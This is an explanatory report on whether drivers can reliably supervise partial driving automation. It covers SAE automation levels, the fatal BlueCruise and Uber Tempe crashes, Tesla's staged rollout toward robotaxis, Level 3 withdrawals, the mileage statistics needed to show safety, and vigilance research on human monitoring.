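# Supervised Driver Assistance: Can Drivers Stay Attentive, and Is Relying on Them a Sound Safety Design?

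## Driver assistance and the driver's duty to supervise

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches while the driver watches the road. Engineers call this partial driving automation, or Level 2. The driver stays responsible throughout and has to correct the car's mistakes, often without any warning from the car. Partial automation is common on highways, and some versions now also drive on city streets.

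On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Ford's hands-free feature, BlueCruise, was steering and holding a speed of about 75 mph. The road was straight, dry and lit. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes sharply and missed a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the center lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the collision killed the driver of the Honda.

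The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the drive in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Part of the explanation is that Ford designed the adaptive cruise control that manages speed for BlueCruise not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. At high speed and long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford worried about false alarms and the effect of needless braking on surrounding traffic. The car's separate emergency braking system was on but did not detect a hazard. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph rule.

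The driver was therefore responsible for noticing the Honda. In the last five seconds, the car covered roughly 550 feet. The driver looked at the road ahead three times in that period, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and otherwise looked at the central screen, where the navigation directions would have appeared. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

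### Who watches the road at each level

The usual terms for describing how driver and car divide the work of driving come from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. The standard first appeared in 2014, and the current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It is voluntary and imposes no requirements on carmakers, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, uses its levels of automation in all its publications and regulatory actions.

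SAE's levels of driving automation are based on the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, planning maneuvers, signaling, and watching for and responding to objects and events, but not choosing a destination or route. The level depends on who performs each part of the task and who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design.

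| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over at the system's limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
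| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person in reserve | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Level 0 includes emergency braking and lane departure warnings, because they only act briefly or alert the driver. It also includes ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to traffic. At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a gap to the vehicle in front. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed.

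The driver's duty is formally the same at Levels 1 and 2. SAE calls it supervising, which means monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate, and performing the rest of the driving task. In SAE's example, a driver notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. But at Level 2 the car has taken over both steering and speed control, so almost all the driver has left to do is watch. Drivers of ordinary cars look away briefly to tune the radio or adjust the heating, and SAE's definition of monitoring also leaves room for short looks away.

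A Level 2 feature monitors the road well enough to follow lane lines and the traffic ahead, but SAE notes that it cannot recognize or respond to some events. SAE does not count a momentary lapse of this kind as a "system failure" if it results from the feature's inherent design limits. By that definition, the Ford's failure to slow for the Honda would probably count as a known kind of limitation that the driver was expected to handle.

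### The line between Levels 2 and 3

At Level 3 the car performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driver's seat, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, no longer has to watch the road. This user must still respond to an alert, usually called a takeover request, and notice obvious mechanical trouble such as a burst tire. SAE compares this to a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having monitored the phone.

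A Level 3 car has to alert the person early enough for them to respond, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. For example, if a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it requests a takeover and the person drives around the scene. The feature therefore has to recognize when it is approaching its limits. A Level 2 feature is not required to do this, so it can go wrong without detecting the problem or alerting the driver, who then has to notice it unaided.

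Ford's remote data collection recorded about ten minutes of the San Antonio drive, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. Twice in that time the car displayed a message telling the driver to put hands on the wheel, and both times the driver did so within two seconds. The driver later failed to react to a stationary car. This is only one driver, and distraction explains a lot here, but responding to a prompt is clearly a different task from spotting an unannounced hazard. Level 2 depends on drivers spotting such hazards, which is the harder task.

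PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public education campaign, tells people that up to Level 2 "you are driving", even if their feet are off the pedals and they aren't steering. From Level 3, it says, they are not driving while the feature is on, even if they are in the driver's seat. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. It adds that levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car might offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a parking garage.

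Level 3 automation is still rare. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz was the only carmaker offering it in the United States, and Ford and General Motors were both aiming for 2028, according to The News Wheel's *Ford Plans to Launch ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving in a $30,000 Electric Truck*. Nearly all the automation that private buyers use today requires them to supervise it.

### Where a feature works, and where the hands go

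Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to function. These conditions can include road type, speed, weather, daylight, region and the presence of lane markings. SAE's examples include a cruise control feature for freeways in fair weather and a driverless vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

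A feature's domain is independent of its level, and an accurate description needs both. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level. Makers must design Level 3 and 4 features not to operate outside their domains. SAE has no similar requirement at Level 2, where the driver judges whether the feature suits the road.

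Ford BlueCruise has two modes, which differ mainly in where they work and whether the driver must hold the wheel. The hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph on any type of road, provided that the lane is wide and straight enough and has visible markings on both sides. The hands-free mode works only in what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are highways with entrance and exit ramps that Ford's supplier has mapped in detail. Its maximum cruising speed is 80 mph, and a driver who accelerates beyond that drops back into the hands-required mode. (These figures are for the 2022 Mach-E with the first version of the software.) In both modes a camera checks where the driver is looking, and the manual makes the driver "responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

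Ford introduced BlueCruise on the Mach-E in 2021, and BlueCruise drivers passed a billion hands-free miles in the fall of 2026 (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Ford says its Blue Zones cover about 95% of highways in 16 European markets. A second generation, due in 2027 on a small electric pickup, will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, but still "under a driver's watchful eye" (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*).

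SAE has no separate level for hands-free driving, because its definitions don't depend on where the driver's hands are. The trade press uses "Level 2+" as a loose label for Level 2 features that do more than hold a lane and a speed. ClubAlfa's *Ford expands hands-free driving to more models* applies it to BlueCruise. SAE rejects qualified and fractional levels, such as 2.5, because they make it unclear who is responsible for what. The driver of a "Level 2+" car has the same duties as any other Level 2 driver.

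### What a level does not measure

The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level to express how it intends to divide the work between car and person. SAE explicitly says that the levels are not a scale of ability, so a feature's level does not change with how well it performs. In its view, no set of tests can conclusively establish the level.

If a company is testing a robotaxi that it intends to be Level 4, the feature counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, ready to intervene. That test driver may be doing the same work as a customer in a Level 2 car.

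Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the most prominent example of a highly capable Level 2 feature. It uses eight cameras and a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. According to *Article 39*, the safety dashboard that supports Tesla's application for European approval, FSD handles lane changes, highway exits, traffic lights, roundabouts and turns at intersections, and drives around pedestrians and cyclists. By Tesla's count, owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it. Tesla still classifies it as Level 2, citing SAE's text, because the driver must supervise continuously, watch for whatever the car misses, and intervene when necessary. A cabin camera and steering wheel sensors monitor the driver, and the car slows to a stop if the driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent warnings.

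Tesla's reading of J3016 is correct but incomplete. Daily Sabah's *Tesla renames FSD to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe after criticism* reports that the company plans to drop the word "Supervised" once human supervision is no longer necessary. Tesla evidently intends a higher level for the product in the long term than it does now, and SAE's rule lets the manufacturer say which intention the label reflects. A buyer cannot tell from the "Level 2" label how much the car can do, or tell from the car's abilities whether it is safe to look away.

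Tesla's name for the feature has added to the confusion. SAE advises against using the term "self-driving" at all, because people apply it to everything from cars with no driver to cars that automate only part of the driving. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the feature for use in the Netherlands in April 2026 but stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". Drivers there may take their hands off the wheel, but they remain responsible and must be able to take over immediately. In October 2026, after pressure from Germany's transport ministry, Tesla renamed the European version Tesla Assisted Driving, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The new name appears on the car's display and in the manual. Tesla has kept the old name in the United States. RDW warns that the software and functions of the European and US versions are not directly comparable.

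SAE also says that its levels do not imply any hierarchy of merit, sophistication or "order of deployment". Nothing in J3016 requires a company to sell a Level 2 car before a Level 4 one. SAE is not entirely consistent on this, because in a passage on how it adapted an earlier German scheme, it describes categories that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels". Ford is moving step by step, from hands-free driving today to eyes-off driving planned for 2028, and Tesla hopes to move from supervised to unsupervised driving. Those are business and engineering strategies, and they need their own justification.

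Any such defense has to assume something about how the driver behaves. RDW holds that Tesla's system makes a positive contribution to road safety when used correctly. The European Transport Safety Council, which has long objected to hands-off assistance, singled out that statement in its letter to the authority, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). SAE's levels cannot settle whether drivers will use the system correctly, because they describe the role that a design gives to the driver, whatever the driver actually does. By SAE's definition, a driver who has stopped monitoring the road still has the role of driver, as the person in the Mach-E did until the moment of impact. The definitions do not establish whether people can watch a car that steers correctly for hours and still catch its rare mistake within a few seconds, without a warning.

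## The case for supervised release first, and the case against it

Companies that sell supervised features usually describe them as a stage on the way to cars that need no driver. The argument for this order rests on four premises:

1. An early system will fail in rare situations that its developers did not meet in testing.
2. A driver who is watching can catch most of those failures in time.
3. Supervised driving brings the failures to light, so the developers can fix them.
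4. When the supervised record is good enough, the company can safely remove the supervisor.

Few engineers dispute that early systems fail in rare situations. In the 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, described one of its cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a road in Mountain View, California. The car slowed down and handled the situation, but probably no one writing test cases in advance would have thought of it.

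The other premises are more contentious. People tend to monitor reliable machines badly, so the driver may be a poor safeguard. Even if drivers supervise well, a system's good safety record under supervision may not predict how safe it would be without it.

### Tesla's argument for early release

The best-known defense of early release is *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla had been selling Autopilot, its highway assistance feature, for nine months, and weeks earlier it had disclosed the first known U.S. death of a driver using it. Some critics wanted Tesla to disable the feature. Musk replied that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would therefore be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability.

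Musk also argued that early release would help Tesla build a better system, because the company could learn from its customers' driving. They were driving just over 3 million miles a day, and Musk expected regulators worldwide to want something like 6 billion miles before they approved true self-driving. At that pace, Tesla would have needed about five and a half years.

These two claims are separate. If drivers are safer with Autopilot than without it, that is a reason to sell it even if it never leads to anything else. The learning argument is a reason to sell it even if the immediate benefit is small, but only if what Tesla learns from supervised cars applies to unsupervised ones.

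Musk's evidence for the immediate benefit was thin. The national death rate was one per 89 million miles, and Musk wrote that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. One known death over that distance would be about half the national rate, but a single death is very little to base a rate on. The 95% confidence interval for one death in 178 million miles runs from about 0.01 to 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and the national rate of about 1.1 is well inside it. Owners also used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads even without Autopilot. Tesla has since published far more data, but people still disagree about how to interpret it.

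The phrase "when used correctly" matters here because it assumes the driver is watching. Tesla knew drivers might not be, and Musk said the company called Autopilot "beta" partly to reduce complacency, meaning drivers' tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. He promised to remove the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. FSD also carried the beta label until 2024, when Tesla replaced it with "Supervised".

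### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Deaths are rare per mile, so it takes an enormous amount of driving to measure how often a car kills. The simplest case is a fleet that has not killed anyone yet. Suppose that its true death rate is *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

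e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. Using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they got about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The current death rate is close to the one RAND used. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the first-half rate in 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate. As human drivers become safer, automated cars have to drive further to show that they are as safe.

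| Benchmark for human drivers | Events per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are lower bounds, because a large enough fleet will eventually kill someone. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate near 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which the fleet would cause about 96 deaths. If automated cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a standard significance test using about 5 billion miles of data would detect the improvement only about half the time.

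The best argument for releasing a supervised product to customers is that they can drive that far, which no company can do with its own test cars. Tesla's 2016 fleet would have covered 275 million miles in about three months, and owners have now driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD, which exceeds the total Musk expected regulators to want.

Kalra and Paddock drew a different conclusion from their numbers, arguing that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other ways to demonstrate reliability, along with regulations that can adapt as evidence comes in. Their calculation also concerns fully self-driving cars, whereas the many miles customers drive in supervised cars include a human driver who is expected to monitor the system and intervene.

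### What supervised miles measure

A supervised car crashes when the machine makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it. Let *f* be the rate at which the car would cause deaths if nobody intervened, and *m* the fraction of those fatal mistakes that the driver misses. The death rate on supervised miles is then roughly *f* × *m*. (This leaves out deaths that drivers cause by overriding a car that was driving well.) Very different cars can produce the same supervised record, as these invented numbers show:

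| Deaths per 100 million miles if nobody intervened (*f*) | Share of fatal mistakes the driver misses (*m*) | Deaths per 100 million supervised miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

With supervisors, all of these fleets look about twice as safe as the average US vehicle, so a company cannot tell from its supervised death rate alone which car it has. Without supervisors, the car in the top row would kill people at about 45 times the national rate, while the car in the bottom row would be slightly safer than average.

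The same arithmetic applies to the worry that drivers relax as the machine improves. If a software update halves *f* and drivers respond by missing twice as large a share of the remaining mistakes, the supervised death rate doesn't change.

A company can learn more by studying interventions as well as deaths. Kalra and Paddock note that developers with trained test drivers can analyze an incident afterward and assess what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. This estimates *f* directly, but it depends on good recordings and a believable simulation of how other road users would have reacted. It also works less well with customers, who take over for many reasons, including impatience and a missed exit, and who don't file reports. Intervention data also leave out mistakes that the driver didn't notice and that caused no harm.

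For most of the time FSD has been available, the public could not check any of this. Electrek, a trade news site that follows Tesla closely, wrote in 2025 that the company did not publish data on how much safer FSD was than human drivers and instead cited measures such as miles between critical disengagements. Tesla has since prepared a dossier for European regulators that contains much more, including crash rates by type of road. In it, Tesla acknowledges that the comparisons across its customer fleet don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which can affect whether a driver turns the feature on.

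In the same dossier, Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how well it drives would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design", because its safety also comes from the driver's ability to take over, driver monitoring, driver education and limits on the system. This is a reasonable account of a supervised product. But if the driver is part of what makes the safety record good, the record is weak evidence about how safe the same car would be without a driver.

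Tesla's 6.5 billion miles also include years of driving by versions of the software it has since replaced, among them older ones that relied heavily on hand-written rules. Anyone using the total as evidence about the current version has to argue that the older miles are still relevant.

### Google's trial and its decision to drop the supervisor

Google tested supervised highway driving on its own employees and concluded that it was the wrong product. Waymo, the company that Google's self-driving project later became, describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). By the fall of 2012, the software was good enough that the team wanted people outside the project to try it, and volunteers from elsewhere in Google took Lexus cars for their commutes. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into one lane and switched on the automation. The team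 told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

The volunteers loved the car. One woman had enough energy after work to exercise and cook dinner, because traffic no longer exhausted her. A Porsche driver who first called the idea stupid later told Urmson that everyone should have such a car. But the cameras also recorded one volunteer turning around at 65 mph to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Other volunteers napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017), which reported on the videos when Waymo finally showed them to journalists.

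John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time of that report, called the findings "pretty scary" and said that people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the napping incident, he said, the company decided to concentrate on cars that need no human intervention. Astro Teller, who ran the Google division behind the project, told the Wall Street Journal that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer", as quoted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*.

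The evidence from the trial consists of anecdotes from the company that ran it. Waymo has not published how often the volunteers looked away or for how long, and its people differ on some basic facts. Waymo says the trial started in 2012, while Urmson dated it to 2013 and put the number of volunteers at 100. A year later he said that 140 employees had tested the cars, according to *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016). None of the accounts mentions a crash. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it went on to build a driverless taxi business and argued publicly against systems that hand control back to people.

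Still, the volunteers had strong reasons to behave well: they had two hours of training, had signed a promise, were being filmed, and worked for the company whose technology they were testing. Ordinary customers get less preparation. The main thing Google's cars lacked compared with today's was software that detects when a driver looks away and sounds a warning. Google's trial can't show how much that software helps.

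Urmson concluded that "the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get." On this view, a company can't reach an unsupervised car by gradually improving a supervised one, because the driver gets worse along the way. He compared this approach to hoping that if you practice jumping hard enough, you will one day be able to fly.

Urmson also argued that a driver-assistance system cannot brake whenever it is unsure if a pedestrian will step into the road, because customers won't accept a car that keeps braking for nothing. It leaves the decision to the driver. A car with no driver has to handle the uncertainty itself, so it slows down to get a better view. Ford left this kind of decision to the driver when it designed BlueCruise not to slow, at high speed, for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Having a supervising driver lets engineers accept more missed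 hazards in exchange for a smoother ride.

Urmson's argument is strong for the driver-assistance systems of 2015 but weaker for newer ones. FSD now slows for pedestrians and handles intersections, so a supervised system can behave much like a driverless one if its maker wants it to. Urmson also argued that a self-driving car has to make about 100 million correct decisions for every accident a human driver causes, and that assistance technology would never close this gap. This exaggerates the gap because it compares crashes with individual decisions, most of which are trivial.

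In the same talk, Urmson agreed that driver assistance could save a lot of lives in the interim. His disagreement with Tesla was about whether it leads to a car that drives itself.

### Level 3 as a middle course

In principle, Level 3 fixes the weakest part of supervision, because the driver responds to a takeover request instead of watching for unannounced hazards. Waymo still rejected it. Krafcik said the company had judged it unsafe to ask drivers to jump in at the sound of an alert, because someone who hasn't been following the traffic doesn't know what is happening when the alert sounds.

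The main international rule for these systems, UN Regulation 157, gives the driver ten seconds to respond. It limits them to roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h (37 mph). A 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h, but only for a car that can change lanes while bringing itself to a safe stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1,200 feet in ten seconds and has to handle whatever happens on that stretch without help.

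Ten seconds is enough for most people to put their hands on the wheel, but it may not be enough to regain full awareness of the traffic. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites road experiments in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they do in normal driving. It also cites an analysis of 129 studies, which found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they aren't holding a device, and when the alert combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Most of this research took place in simulators.

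Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners in the Netherlands, into a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams but was controlled by a hidden human driver. The researchers told the assessors that they did not need to watch the road, but most kept watching it, looking ahead for trouble and sometimes taking over before any alert. The researchers suggest that this blurs the line between Level 2 and Level 3. But eight experts on a short first ride are about the least likely people to become complacent, and Google's volunteers did become complacent over several weeks.

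Level 3 systems have driven too few miles for a useful crash record, and the market for them shrank in 2026. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system in the United States, in late 2023 and withdrew it in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). It worked only below 40 mph on certain highways in California and Nevada. In Germany, Mercedes had raised the system's maximum speed to 95 km/h (59 mph).

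BMW also dropped its Level 3 system, which cost €6,000 and worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The new 7 Series instead has a supervised system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they watch the road. BMW sells a similar system on another model for €1,450. BMW's research chief said in March 2026 that demand was not high enough to make Level 3 profitable, S&P Global (2026) reports. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its own Level 3 program in 2025.

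The carmakers' reasons were cost, weak demand and regulation. At Level 3, legal responsibility shifts from the driver to the manufacturer while the system is on. A Level 3 system also needs backup steering, braking and power, because the car has to keep going safely if a part fails while the driver is reading. McKinsey estimated that developing such a system can cost up to $1.5 billion, nearly twice as much as a Level 2 system, according to Ta Nea's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters analysis. In that analysis, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that going straight to Level 4 may make more sense.

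BMW's customers can now take their hands off the wheel at more than twice the old speed, for less money, but they must watch the road again. A supervised feature is easier to sell because the manufacturer does not have to guarantee that the car can drive safely without supervision. None of the carmakers gave greater safety as its reason, so this does not prove that supervision is safer.

Some carmakers still plan to sell eyes-off systems. General Motors will introduce its system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to full-size SUVs and pickups, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Ford is also aiming for 2028. China has approved its first Level 3 cars for public roads, from Changan and BAIC. Mercedes, at least, still treats supervised release as the stage before Level 3. It told WardsAuto that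 it is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, and that its new supervised system already has the sensors and computing for it.

### Professional supervisors and the Tempe crash

Companies that reject supervised products still use human supervisors to develop driverless cars. California, for example, required trained drivers behind the wheel when Google's project (now Waymo) was testing there. By 2015 Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries. Kalra and Paddock point out that this was too little driving to compare the fleet's injury or death rate with that of human drivers. So Waymo also relied on people to catch rare failures, and on supervised miles to reveal them. But its supervisors were trained employees working on chosen routes, and the company could review every drive.

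That kind of supervision failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one paid operator at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

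Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency, to avoid erratic behavior. It relied on the operator to brake instead. The operator had a television show streaming on a phone, looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

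The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of the phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous fall. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

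The crash resembles the one in San Antonio six years later. In both, engineers had limited the car's braking because they worried about false alarms, and relied on the driver to respond to the rare real hazard. Both drivers were looking at a screen. The Tempe crash also shows that a salary and a professional duty don't guarantee attention.

It is only one crash, though, and other companies' test drivers covered millions of miles without one like it. Employers can also impose safeguards that carmakers cannot easily impose on customers. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each car again and monitored them in real time. A customer can drive alone for as long as they like, and no manager reviews the footage.

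### How Tesla removed the supervisor

Tesla has gone further than any other company in putting the staged argument into practice. In October 2020 it gave the city-driving version of FSD to a small group of selected customers. In 2021 it let other owners ask to join, and admitted those with the highest "Safety Score", which it calculated from their recent driving. The score counted hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, forward collision warnings, and the times Autopilot shut itself off because the driver ignored its warnings. Every item but the last measured how well people drove by hand, so the score was at best indirect evidence that they would watch the car properly.

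In November 2022 Tesla opened the feature to every owner in North America who had paid for it. This greatly increased the miles driven with it and ended Tesla's screening of drivers. Tesla had internal test results, but it had published no comparison that would let outsiders judge whether the new drivers were supervising as well as the early ones.

Tesla then launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, mainly for influencers and a few selected customers, with a safety operator in the front passenger seat. In December it tested cars with nobody in the front, and in January 2026 it began paid rides with no monitor in the car, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. At first, only a few cars ran without monitors, alongside a larger fleet that still carried them.

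Observers noticed another Tesla following the empty-seat cars. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose, though some people thought it carried monitors who could step in remotely. If so, Tesla moved its supervisors to a second car before removing them. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August 2026 the whole Austin fleet appeared to be operating without human supervision in the cars.

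On September 3, 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). These miles bear directly on whether the car is safe alone, but there are still very few of them. Even if none of them involved a death, the formula above would show only that the death rate is below about 300 per 100 million miles, or about 270 times the national rate. A million miles is also too few to show that the cars crash less often than people do, which would take at least 1.6 million miles without a reportable crash.

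Tesla's defenders reasonably reply that a company can limit the harm without proving safety in advance. Even if the robotaxis were ten times as deadly as the average vehicle, the chance that they would kill anyone over a million miles would be about 10%. By starting with a few cars in one city and expanding as the record grows, Tesla exposes the public to a small risk at each step and can stop if things go wrong. This is a sound way to remove a supervisor, and it is roughly what Waymo did. But the evidence comes from the unsupervised miles themselves, so this approach doesn't require customers to supervise billions of miles first.

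Those customer miles supplied training data that may have been essential to Tesla's system, but driverless cars can be developed without them. Waymo, which has never sold a supervised feature to the public, passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel in July 2025.

Tesla's next car, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel, so its owner has no way to take over. Tesla says customers may receive the first ones by the end of 2026, though they will not be able to use them yet, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. Owners of Tesla's other models can use FSD today by watching the road, but the Cybercab is of no use until Tesla can run it unsupervised.

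## Why people monitor reliable automation poorly

The argument for supervised release assumes that a driver who is watching will catch most of the car's mistakes in time. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, first in radar observers and later in pilots and plant operators, and have found several ways it can fail. People often call all of these failures complacency, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

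### Mackworth's clock

During World War II, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams, describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory at the request of the Royal Air Force.

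Mackworth's Clock Test simulated a radar screen. A pointer moved around a dial in equal steps, like the second hand of a clock, and occasionally jumped a double step. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more gradually. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have found it in many later experiments. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

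*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories in which signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, observers caught about 85% of the signals at first and about 75% by the end. In the other two, they began at around 70% and ended a little above 50%. Performance declined, but people who had been watching for an hour or more still caught at least half of the signals. The starting level is just as worrying for anyone who relies on human monitors, because fresh observers with nothing else to do already missed between 15% and a third of the signals.

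Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on the observer's performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that owner's manuals, which mostly rely on urging, may do little to keep drivers attentive. An alert that sounds when a driver looks away is more like the interruptions and feedback that did help.

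### What declines during a watch

An observer who misses more signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may just be more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. It assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence, more on average when there is a real signal, and that the observer responds when the evidence passes a threshold. Let *H* be the share of real signals that the observer reports, *F* the share of other events that the observer reports by mistake, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

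sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose an observer starts by reporting 85% of signals and 5% of other events, which gives a *d′* of about 2.7. An hour later, the observer reports 75% of signals. If false alarms have also fallen, to a little over 2%, *d′* is still about 2.7 and the observer has only become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 5%, *d′* has dropped to about 2.3, so the observer has become worse at telling signals from other events.

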